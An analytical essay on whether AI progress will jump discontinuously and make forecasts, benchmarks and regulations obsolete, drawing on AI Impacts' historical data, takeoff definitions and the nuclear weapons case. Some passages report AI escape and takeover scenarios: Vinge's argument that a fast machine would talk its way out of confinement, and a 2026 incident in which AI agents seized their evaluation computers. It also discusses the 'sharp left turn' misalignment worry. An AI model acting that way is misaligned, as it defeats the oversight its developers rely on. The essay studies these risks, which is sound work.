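# Discontinuous AI progress and whether capabilities will outrun the frameworks used to understand them

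## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

Discontinuous AI progress is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, far larger than earlier improvement would suggest. Writers on AI have argued for decades about whether such a jump is likely, usually focusing on the arrival of systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The dispute matters in practice because governments, companies and researchers rely on forecasts, tests, safety techniques and laws, nearly all of which they built by watching existing systems and assuming that the next ones would resemble them.

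Those who think that this stock is about to lose its value usually argue in two steps:

1. **The jump claim.** At some point AI capabilities will rise abruptly, far above the level that their earlier trend predicts.
2. **The obsolescence claim.** When that happens, the frameworks people use to understand and govern AI will stop working.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) writes that regulation will gradually take hold if AI follows the path of electricity or computing, but that familiar laws, trends and governance tools could soon be obsolete if AI marks a real break. Makrehchi doubts that the break will be total, since history offers no example of a total break.

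The claim that AI progress is discontinuous and the claim that capabilities will outrun existing frameworks need separate evidence, because either can be true without the other. A sudden leap in chess-playing wouldn't make safety rules obsolete, and a tax code can fall badly behind an economy that grows by 3% a year.

### Vinge's version

The classic statement comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A second version, *Technological Singularity*, has "our old models", which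 makes it clearer that he meant whatever people had learned from the world before the event.

Vinge's reasoning starts from computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. If that trend continued, machines would match the power of a human brain and then pass it. Greater-than-human intelligence would speed up research, including the research that creates still greater intelligence, so each advance would come sooner than the last. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion." Vinge used an analogy to suggest how large the change would be. Animals adapt to new problems at about the speed of natural selection, while humans can simulate outcomes in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from animals.

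The analogy supports a large difference in speed. It gives less support to the idea that every model fails, because a process that follows a known course still follows it when it runs a thousand times faster. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of another kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight. The full obsolescence claim depends on strong superhumanity, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like.

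He also discussed particular frameworks. Science-fiction writers, he wrote, felt an "opaque wall" across the future when they tried to extrapolate. He argued that physical confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually give them advice that happened to set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Legal bans, he thought, would only ensure that someone else got there first. The arguments from competition don't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities, because rivals would undercut a strict rule just as surely if progress took thirty years.

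In the essay, Vinge extrapolated a smooth trend to predict when extrapolation would stop working. This creates some tension but no contradiction, since a trend can hold until something new begins. His prediction of a jump was still a forecast from continuous data, and he named an observation that would count against it. If hardware curves levelled off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate the complexity of their own work, the singularity might never come.

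### A jump, a new rate, plain speed and a surprise

Testing the claim about jumps requires a way to measure them. AI Impacts, a research group that collects data on past technologies, measures them in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a series that had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units when last recorded, five years ago. A new development now brings the value to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

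People use the word "discontinuous" for at least three other things. The invented series below, one value per year, show the differences.

| What happened | Values | How to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 10, 12, 14, 16, 58, 60, 62 | One step of 42 at an old rate of 2 a year: 21 years of progress in one year, a 20-year discontinuity. Then the old rate resumes. |
| Trend break | 10, 12, 14, 16, 22, 28, 34 | The rate goes from 2 to 6 a year and stays there. No single step is worth more than 3 years of earlier progress. |
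| Fast but smooth progress | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 | The value doubles every year from start to finish. Every point lies on the trend. |
| Surprise to forecasters | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 | Nothing changes in the series. The forecasters had expected it to stop at 14. |

The smooth series ends ten times higher than the one with the jump. At least with these numbers, the doubling is therefore a bigger reason than the jump to worry about how capable AI will be in six years.

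The label a series gets depends partly on the line the analyst draws through it. Suppose the doubling series has reached 80. An exponential curve predicts 160 for the next year, so a value of 160 fits the trend. A straight line from 10 to 80 rises by about 23 a year, so the same step to 160 equals more than three years of progress in one year. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* deals with a related case, a series that is flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards. The group may judge a point from 1992 against the steep line since 1967, to avoid counting an old change of rate as a new jump. That seems right, but it is a judgement, and a critic who kept the earlier baseline would report a discontinuity where AI Impacts reports none.

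A real data series can also contain both a trend break and jumps in level. According to AI Impacts, book production in Western Europe had a trend break after the invention of the printing press, when its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. The same series also has two jumps in level after the press.

Surprise, unlike a discontinuity, is a fact about the forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large survey of experts on when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median answer moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Such a shift doesn't require a jump in any measured ability, and according to the same report, merely framing the question differently changes the answer by ten to fifteen years. Experts' surprise is therefore weak evidence for a discontinuity.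 A discontinuity can also happen without surprising experts. Engineers know the span of a record bridge from the drawings years before it opens, so they expect the jump in the record.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Much of the debate is instead about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which is called "fast" or "slow" depending on how long it takes. Kokotajlo's note for AI Impacts gives the scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale doesn't specify what has to happen for a takeoff to count as complete.

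Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more precise test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

"Slow" is a misleading name for Christiano's slow takeoff. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. In his scenario, the growth rate would rise sixfold, to about 19% a year, for output to double in four years, and then roughly fivefold, to 100% a year, for it to double in one. On Bostrom's scale, this would probably count as a moderate takeoff.

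A slow takeoff might not feel slow to the people living through it either. A calculation in the LessWrong forum discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. AI output was therefore about 33% of human output one year before that year began, 11% two years before, 4% three years before and 1% four years before. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy doubles over those four years, so Christiano's condition holds. Yet AI adds only about 2.5% to the economy in the first of the four years, which a finance ministry could easily mistake for ordinary good growth.

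The AI safety textbook by the French centre CeSIA stresses that speed and smoothness are separate properties, so a fast takeoff can still be continuous. The blog essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimates about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

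By Christiano's test, the Industrial Revolution was slow and the coming of agriculture, which was spread over thousands of years, was fast. Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling in at most four times as many years. He found only two candidates, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC and between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and the data for such early dates are thin. According to the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, used both revolutions as models of gradual change. Hanson was judging by the number of years they took, while Christiano's test compares growth with earlier growth, so the same process can be gradual by one standard and abrupt by the other.

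World output is also a late indicator. A model could acquire a dangerous ability well before firms had reorganised around it, and a takeoff that looked slow in the economic statistics would then not reassure the people responsible for security.

### How a framework stops working

The obsolescence claim is harder to define than the jump claim because "frameworks" can mean several things. Four kinds matter here. A forecast predicts when an ability will arrive. A measure quantifies what a model can do now, usually with a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. A safety method keeps a model's behaviour within bounds through training, monitoring or confinement. A rule, written by a legislature or a company, sets out what a developer must do. These frameworks depend on each other. For example, the value of a rule that requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 80 on some test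 depends on how well that test measures ability.

They can fail in three quite different ways.

A benchmark can become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. On a test of 100 questions, models that answer 98 and 99 correctly look almost equal, however much their abilities differ. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate, meaning that top scores cluster near the maximum, within two years of release. This is the mildest failure, because people can see it coming and can fix it by writing a harder test.

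In other cases a measure stops tracking the danger while it is still well below its maximum. Suppose a law regulates lorries by engine size, because heavy lorries have always needed big engines. Manufacturers then learn to build small engines that pull just as much. The inspectors still measure engines correctly, but the heaviest lorries escape the law. This is worse than a measure reaching its maximum, because nothing in the measurements shows the problem, and somebody has to notice that engine size no longer tracks the danger.

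The hardest failure to repair is a missing concept. A traffic code may regulate the licence, sobriety and eyesight of "the driver" in detail but have no provision for a car without one. Extending a scale or improving a gauge would not supply the missing concept. Vinge had this failure in mind when he described strong superhumanity. The obsolescence claim is most plausible here, because people cannot easily prepare a category for something they have not imagined.

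The three failures depend on jumps to different degrees. Steady growth is enough to exhaust a scale, and a change of technique can make a measure track the wrong thing even without acceleration. Only the missing concept is naturally linked to sudden novelty, but a concept can also be missing for a technology that took decades to arrive, such as the driverless car.

### A rule that takes eighteen months to revise

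A small calculation shows how much harm speed can do without any jump. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to revise a rule, and suppose the ability that the rule governs doubles every 4 months. If *L* is the revision time and *D* the doubling time, the ability grows during one revision by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*) = 2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23.

The ability stands at 1 when the regulator starts work and doubles every 4 months, so it reaches about 23 by the time the new rule takes effect 18 months later. A rule written for the systems that existed at the start is then out of date by a factor of 23, even though the growth had no discontinuity. If the doubling time were two years, the ability would grow by less than 70% over the same 18 months, and most rules could still work. How outdated a rule becomes depends on the ratio of revision time to doubling time.

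If the same 23-fold rise instead happened in a single day, just after the regulator had started, the two scenarios would look alike at the end of the 18 months but differ in the time before then.

Smooth growth gives people warning, partial evidence and time to react. An office that measures capabilities every three months finds a rise of nearly 70% at the first reading and can already project the level for month 18. It can then write the rule for that level instead of the present one, or bring in a stopgap. The systems of month 9 are almost five times as capable as the first ones but still well short of the last, so their accidents are likely to be milder versions of later ones, and people can learn from them. To illustrate the time to react, CeSIA uses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers now find such prompts after release and repair the weakness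 in the next version. That works as long as the next version arrives before the damage is too great. If a system could become too powerful to modify safely before the repair was ready, developers would have to find every such weakness in advance.

The one-day jump takes all of this away. No system of intermediate strength ever exists, and the first evidence comes from the full-strength one.

In one respect, though, smooth growth is worse than a jump. If the ability stays level after the jump, the regulator is exposed for 18 months, and then the revised rule fits. If the ability keeps doubling, every revision is out of date by the time it is finished, unless the regulator uses the warning from earlier growth to plan for further growth. Without that planning, the ability has grown 512-fold by the end of a second revision, and the new rule is again 23 times too weak.

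Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general point as a gap between the consequential capabilities of AI and the combined capacity of developers, institutions and technical systems to understand and restrain it. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, so it can widen without a jump. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the gap is a way of thinking and can't be computed. They also caution that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may have started with a wide margin. The regulator's case needs a similar caution, because although a rule that limits ability goes out of date as ability grows, a duty to report accidents or pay for damage applies at any level of ability.

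Smooth growth and sudden jumps also call for different remedies. For smooth but rapid growth, the obvious ones are to revise frameworks more often and write rules for the capabilities expected next. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. At a doubling time of 4 months, annual assessors would find an eightfold increase each year. Sarma and colleagues also want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. This would shorten the delay after a jump, but monitoring detects a jump after it has happened. On the first day, the only protection would come from safeguards already in place.

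### Four questions for each case

Makrehchi offers five tests of whether AI is still on a normal path: whether simple scaling models still predict performance; whether systems improve themselves without human oversight; whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm; whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress; and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years. These are sensible things to watch, but they do not test the two steps of the argument separately. For example, Makrehchi counts harm growing faster than oversight as evidence for a singularity, but the regulator described above would report the same result even if progress were smooth.

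The cases that follow therefore face four narrower questions:

1. What was the earlier trend, and in which quantity?
2. How large was the departure from it?
3. Which framework failed, and did its scale run out, did it track the wrong thing, or did it lack a concept?
4. Would fast but smooth progress have broken it too?

The answer to the fourth question shows how much the argument depends on the jump. If the answer is yes, the framework was too slow or badly built, and its owners can fix it without settling whether AI will ever jump. If the answer is no, the case is a real instance of what the two-step argument describes, and revising the framework faster would not have helped.

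## Nuclear weapons and the historical record of technological jumps

The atomic bomb is the past technology most likely to support the two-step argument. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945, the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, according to Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). Grace is also a main author on the AI Impacts investigation into how often technologies jump like this and whether anything predicts it.

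### Measuring the bomb

AI Impacts begins with a quantity that has a historical record, such as the height of the tallest building. A researcher judges what shape the record has had so far, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and when the current trend began. AI Impacts (2019) then calculates the yearly rate from the first and last points of that trend, without fitting a line through all the points. The size of a jump is the number of years of progress it represents at that rate, minus the years that actually passed. A jump of more than 100 years counts as large. AI Impacts also calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier record was regular enough that the new point is clearly out of line with it.

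If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of improvement arrives in one day, the subtraction gives a discontinuity of zero, even though people alive that day might experience the change as abrupt.

The group measured explosives by their "relative effectiveness factor", the number of kilograms of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the factor rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 in 1945.

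1. Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings. Two doublings in 1,000 years is one every 500 years.
2. Going from 2 to 4,500 is a 2,250-fold increase, or about 11.1 doublings.
3. At 500 years each, 11.1 doublings would have taken about 5,600 years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the group's data on individual explosives to calculate that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in explosive energy per unit of weight. If anything, this understates the jump, because the nuclear figure counts the weight of the whole bomb, while the conventional figures count only the explosive.

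The jump's size in years of earlier progress depends heavily on the assumed curve. With Grace's round figures, a straight line rises by 0.0015 a year, which would make the jump worth about 3 million years. AI Impacts reports only that a straight line, or an exponential curve that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. The number of years therefore means little here, but the jump is large on any reasonable trend line.

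Progress did not return to its old rate after the jump. Grace puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times TNT, about 1,100 times better than in 1945. That is ten doublings in fifteen years, or one every eighteen months, whereas a doubling had previously taken centuries. Part of this growth may also have come in a jump, when thermonuclear weapons arrived.

Nuclear weapons were the largest jump in the history of explosives, but the available estimates don't clearly show that early ones made explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that one early atomic bomb cost $335 million to produce, in 2014 dollars, and was equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 per ton. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises that figure to $111,000. TNT had cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, and the same explosive power from ammonium nitrate about $5,600. These comparisons are rough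 and probably overstate the bomb's relative cost, since the conventional prices don't include casings and fuses. There is also no long series of prices from which to calculate a discontinuity.

In his post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano compared the cost per person killed by nuclear and conventional weapons. By his rough estimate, the nuclear bombs made during the war cost about as much per death as firebombing, with development costs spread across them. By 1950, when the stockpile held more than 100 bombs, they were ten times cheaper. On this measure, nuclear weapons overtook conventional ones over about four years.

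### Ten large jumps among 38 trends

The AI Impacts investigation covered 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of more than a century. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities from 63 events. Most occurred in records so short, sparse or noisy that a departure from the trend was not very surprising. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

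| Event | Quantity | Discontinuity, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
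| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Superconductors are particularly relevant because a scientific framework failed there too. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. By the 1980s the record had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists understood the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconduction above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic with a threshold of around 30 kelvin. This was only a 26-year discontinuity, which Grace thinks was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons. The next year, a related ceramic raised the record to over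 90 kelvin. The theory was therefore already in doubt before the larger jump.

The first transatlantic telegraph shows how narrow a jump can be. Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours, which made it much faster for short messages, but a ship was still faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message and found a jump of two thousand years of progress. It would have found no jump if it had measured the speed of a long newspaper report.

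Penicillin was not a sudden advance in the treatment of syphilis, although it looked like one. American deaths from the disease fell steeply around the time it was introduced, but the fastest fall began slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Neither deaths nor cases departed from their trend by as much as ten years. Earlier drugs already worked, though they were terrible to take. The two AI records in the collection were also smooth. AlexNet, which won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two years of data. Chess progress was so regular that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

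Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, regulators should expect faster progress after a jump.

### Why some technologies jump

The 7,000-year jump in weapons came from a new source of energy. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it from within the nucleus, where there is vastly more of it. There is little in between, so the first weapon to use nuclear energy was bound to be far above the trend. People often point to the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes others to split, but it explains a different jump. The reaction dies out below a critical mass of material and grows explosively above it, so a single pile can suddenly go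 from inert to extremely reactive. Grace notes that Yudkowsky and others usually mean this change when they compare AI to nuclear weapons.

The role of money is harder to judge. The Manhattan Project cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and this concentrated spending may have produced the jump. But Grace (2015) suggests that the government may have spent so much because it could see the jump coming. Physicists mostly came to think a bomb was plausible only from about 1939. On this view, spending a little each year then made no sense, because only a very large project could build one.

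A third possible explanation for these jumps is neglect. When many people care about a quantity, they look hard for ways to improve it and usually find many small ones. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* uses this to explain why the bomb changed power per weight so much and power per dollar so little, since armies cared more about the second. The wider collection of trends fits this idea. Product features that are useful but not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for all other quantities. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, could fire a shell 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, wore out its barrels and carried a small payload. Perhaps engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

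A jump can also come from steady progress in a technology that nobody is yet counting. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic without landing, so they did not appear in the record of crossing speeds. Once they had the range, they crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. The missiles of 1957 followed the same pattern. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds, which were rising faster than aircraft speeds, could plausibly have forecast the jump.

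In 2018, Grace began collecting arguments about how much of this carries over to AI. She explained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that the debate had been disappointing because hardly anyone changed their mind. Some of the arguments start from human evolution. Another starts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games at a superhuman level. The reply is that one jump among many lines of AI research is little evidence of where the next will occur. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts wrote that none of the arguments seemed compelling enough to expect a large jump in AI more than in any other technology, and it called the base rate for technology in general "extremely low". It also called the question open, because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

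That verdict depends on the base rate of large discontinuities. In April 2020 Grace wrote that they had turned out to be more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

### The slightly worse version

The main general argument against jumps comes from Christiano, who argued in 2018 that before anyone works out how to do something, somebody usually works out how to do a slightly worse version of it. The worse version is easier and almost as valuable, so if many people are trying, one of them will build it first. We should therefore expect a slower, more expensive or less reliable AI to change the economy a good deal before one that can transform it arrives.

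Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the strongest exception to gradual technological progress. He explains that physics offers only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear, and that the outcome of a war depends heavily on how much energy a weapon can hold. A designer also can't save money by making an atomic bomb weaker or less reliable, because a bomb below the critical mass doesn't work. AI looks quite different in this respect, since developers can make a model smaller, cheaper or less reliable and still sell it. This difference favours Christiano's view that AI progress will be gradual.

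The aeroplanes, however, show a gap in the argument. Slightly worse aircraft existed before 1919, but they lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, so they scored zero on a measure of transatlantic flight. A worse version can come first, as Christiano says, and people who watch only the final achievement will still see a jump. They get a warning only if they measure what is improving, which here was range.

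By November 2026 Christiano sounded far more alarmed. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a commentary on the interview, quotes him as saying that his most obvious past mistake was underestimating speed, that the pace of AI progress seemed to have roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months, and that there was "very little chance" of a smooth-looking transition.

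These statements change his forecast a great deal but leave the argument about worse versions mostly intact. A doubled pace is a trend break, but the process that worries him, in which AI systems do more and more of AI research, still passes through a series of systems, each somewhat better than the last. He also treats a recent accident as a weaker version of the disaster he fears. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. The lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe this incident as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, without the ambition to go all the way.

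The argument no longer offers the reassurance that readers might have taken from it. According to the same commentary, Christiano thinks the world could get ten years of AI progress in one year. AI Impacts would subtract that year and record a discontinuity of nine years at most, just below its lowest category. AI could therefore advance fast enough to overwhelm the institutions around it without producing a discontinuity by this measure.

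### How far to trust the base rate

AI Impacts says it did not choose its cases at random. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and left about fifty of them unexamined. Of the 38 trends it studied, 12 (32%) had a large robust discontinuity, which the group treats as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar technologies. However, the researchers may have missed some jumps because they followed some trends only for limited periods.

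The choice of curve matters as much as the choice of cases. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But those warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it becomes infinite at a definite date, here in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola, and the navy's own discontinuities disappear when measured against it. That doesn't make the hyperbola the correct curve, since ships did not become infinitely large, and it seems to have taken another forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

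Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged each technology mainly by reading its Wikipedia entry, and found that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those 12 would survive an examination as strict as AI Impacts', which gave him an estimate of 4 in 50, or 8%.

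That is a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%, and we would expect a lower figure if selection had inflated theirs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the one-third was a guess. Sempere also suspected that his own interest in jumps led him to see too many of them.

One reader who replied to Sempere compared the two lists and found that AI Impacts had also examined seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had probably made a big jump. Three of the seven, or about 43%, had large robust discontinuities. But a category as broad as robotics contains many separate technologies, so it may well contain a jump even if jumps are rare. The reader thought that AI might be best treated as such a broad category, in which case the higher figure would be the relevant one.

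Another reader thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was nearly useless, because someone with enough hindsight and archives can always find a quantity that rose smoothly. European ships improved gradually, but they still came as a sudden change to the Aztecs, who hadn't seen the earlier models. I think the objection is right that gradual progress can surprise people, but it goes too far in dismissing measurement. Sempere's list had many technologies for which he found no smooth curve, and a smooth curve is useful to anyone who can observe it in time.

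In a third exchange, one participant imagined a secret $1 trillion project at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Because spending on computing for AI was growing so fast, even a project 10,000 times as large would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. Christiano's ten years of progress in one showed the same weakness in the measure, which is that a big project counts as centuries of progress in a slow field but only a year or two in a fast one.

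Whether discontinuities are measured per year or as a share of progress makes more difference than all of these corrections. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year, or 0.1%. Sempere got a similar figure by multiplying a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has one by a 1% yearly chance if it does. At that rate, a jump in AI over the next decade is very unlikely. But Grace also calculated that 14% of all the progress in her trends came in large robust discontinuities. That figure is the better starting point for estimating whether AI will reach human level during such a jump, because the amount of progress still to be made matters more to that question than the number of years.

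Selection has inflated the 14% as well. Among the trends that had at least one large robust jump, such jumps made up 38% of the progress. If only 8% of technologies ever have one, as Sempere's figure suggests, the share over all technologies falls to about 3%. It seems to me fair to summarize the historical record as 3% to 14% of progress, which is far from negligible. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump, and admitted that he had no principled way of doing so. Christiano told his 2026 audience that an AI takeover, which is a different event, has no reference class at all.

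### Doctrine and law after 1945

The bomb made older military thinking obsolete, but much of the change took years. During the war, air forces had destroyed cities through long campaigns of repeated raids by many aircraft. After August 1945, a single aircraft could do it. Older doctrine included threats and deterrents, but it had no concept of a war that neither side could usefully win. The American strategist Bernard Brodie supplied that concept within a year, when he argued that the main purpose of armed forces would have to change from winning wars to averting them.

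Forces and plans changed more slowly, partly because the bomb's military power also grew slowly. The jump in explosive power was complete in 1945, but refining the material was a huge industrial effort, and the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948. The slow bombers that carried them were also increasingly easy targets for jet fighters. The American monopoly lasted until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Christiano guessed that a four-year lead of this sort was enough for a decisive advantage and a two-year lead was not, but several readers of his post doubted that even four years was enough.

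By 1950 American forces had thoroughly integrated nuclear weapons, on the assumption that they were cheap. According to the Brookings Institution's audit of the programme, quoted by AI Impacts, nobody ever validated this assumption, and the total cost was more than $5 trillion over some fifty years. The Eisenhower administration did not announce its doctrine of massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with nuclear weapons, until 1954. NATO replaced it in 1967 with a doctrine of more graduated responses. In the meantime, the first intercontinental missile had cut the time for a strike between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

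The United States Congress moved quickly, placing atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, but international law took much longer. The great powers failed to agree on a plan for international control that same year. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, the first treaty to ban most nuclear tests was signed in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have the weapons, came into force in 1970, 25 years after the jump. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union explains much of this delay, and it would have slowed negotiations even if the technology had advanced gradually.

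The treaty has also aged better than a limit on explosive power would have, because a rule about who may possess a bomb doesn't depend on the bomb's size. A limit written for the bombs of 1945 would have been out of date by a factor of about 1,000 by 1960. Inspectors can enforce the rule on possession partly because enriching uranium takes unusual equipment and leaves traces.

Smooth progress would also have broken the old doctrine, but with more warning. Suppose that explosive power had doubled every year from 1934. After eleven doublings, it would still have reached the level of the first atomic bombs in 1945, and plans for winning a war by bombing would have failed just as badly once two hostile states could destroy each other's cities. But by 1940 generals and diplomats would have seen bombs 64 times as powerful as TNT, and they could have started arguing about deterrence and inspection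 then. In reality, the people who had six years' warning were mostly physicists and the few officials they convinced.

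## Human evolution and the "sharp left turn"

Human evolution is the only known case of general intelligence developing from something narrower, and people in debates about AI takeoff cite it more often than any invention. The argument has four steps:

1. **Brains changed modestly.** Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and seems to work in much the same way.
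2. **Power over the world grew enormously.** Humans have reached the Moon, and no other animal has built so much as a cart.
3. **The behaviour that evolution had selected for did not carry over.** Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, yet once humans understood reproduction, they invented contraception.
4. **AI training is similar.** It keeps whatever performs well, and nobody designs the resulting mind in detail.

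Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, predicted a "sharp left turn" in a 2022 post, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that an AI system's capabilities will at some point generalize, meaning that they will work far outside the situations it met in training, but that its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its developers intended, will not.

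### A modest change in the brain

Paul Christiano accepts that humans leapt ahead of other animals but doubts that we can infer much about AI from this. In a passage that the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he points out that selection on chimpanzees did not mainly favour making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for them. Even among humans, selection acts mostly on individuals, and passing on knowledge greatly helps the group but barely helps the teacher. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly, which fits his general view that a slightly worse version comes first.

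In a 2021 written discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that the different target makes the human case more striking. Selection for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans produced brains that could also design a nuclear power station. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up many fields at once. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

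This is good evidence that such a change exists, but weaker evidence that AI developers will reach it in one step. Yudkowsky conceded that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are optimizing for generality. He also observed that the AI systems of 2021 were already developing differently from animals, covering more fields than an animal at a comparable stage but understanding each less deeply.

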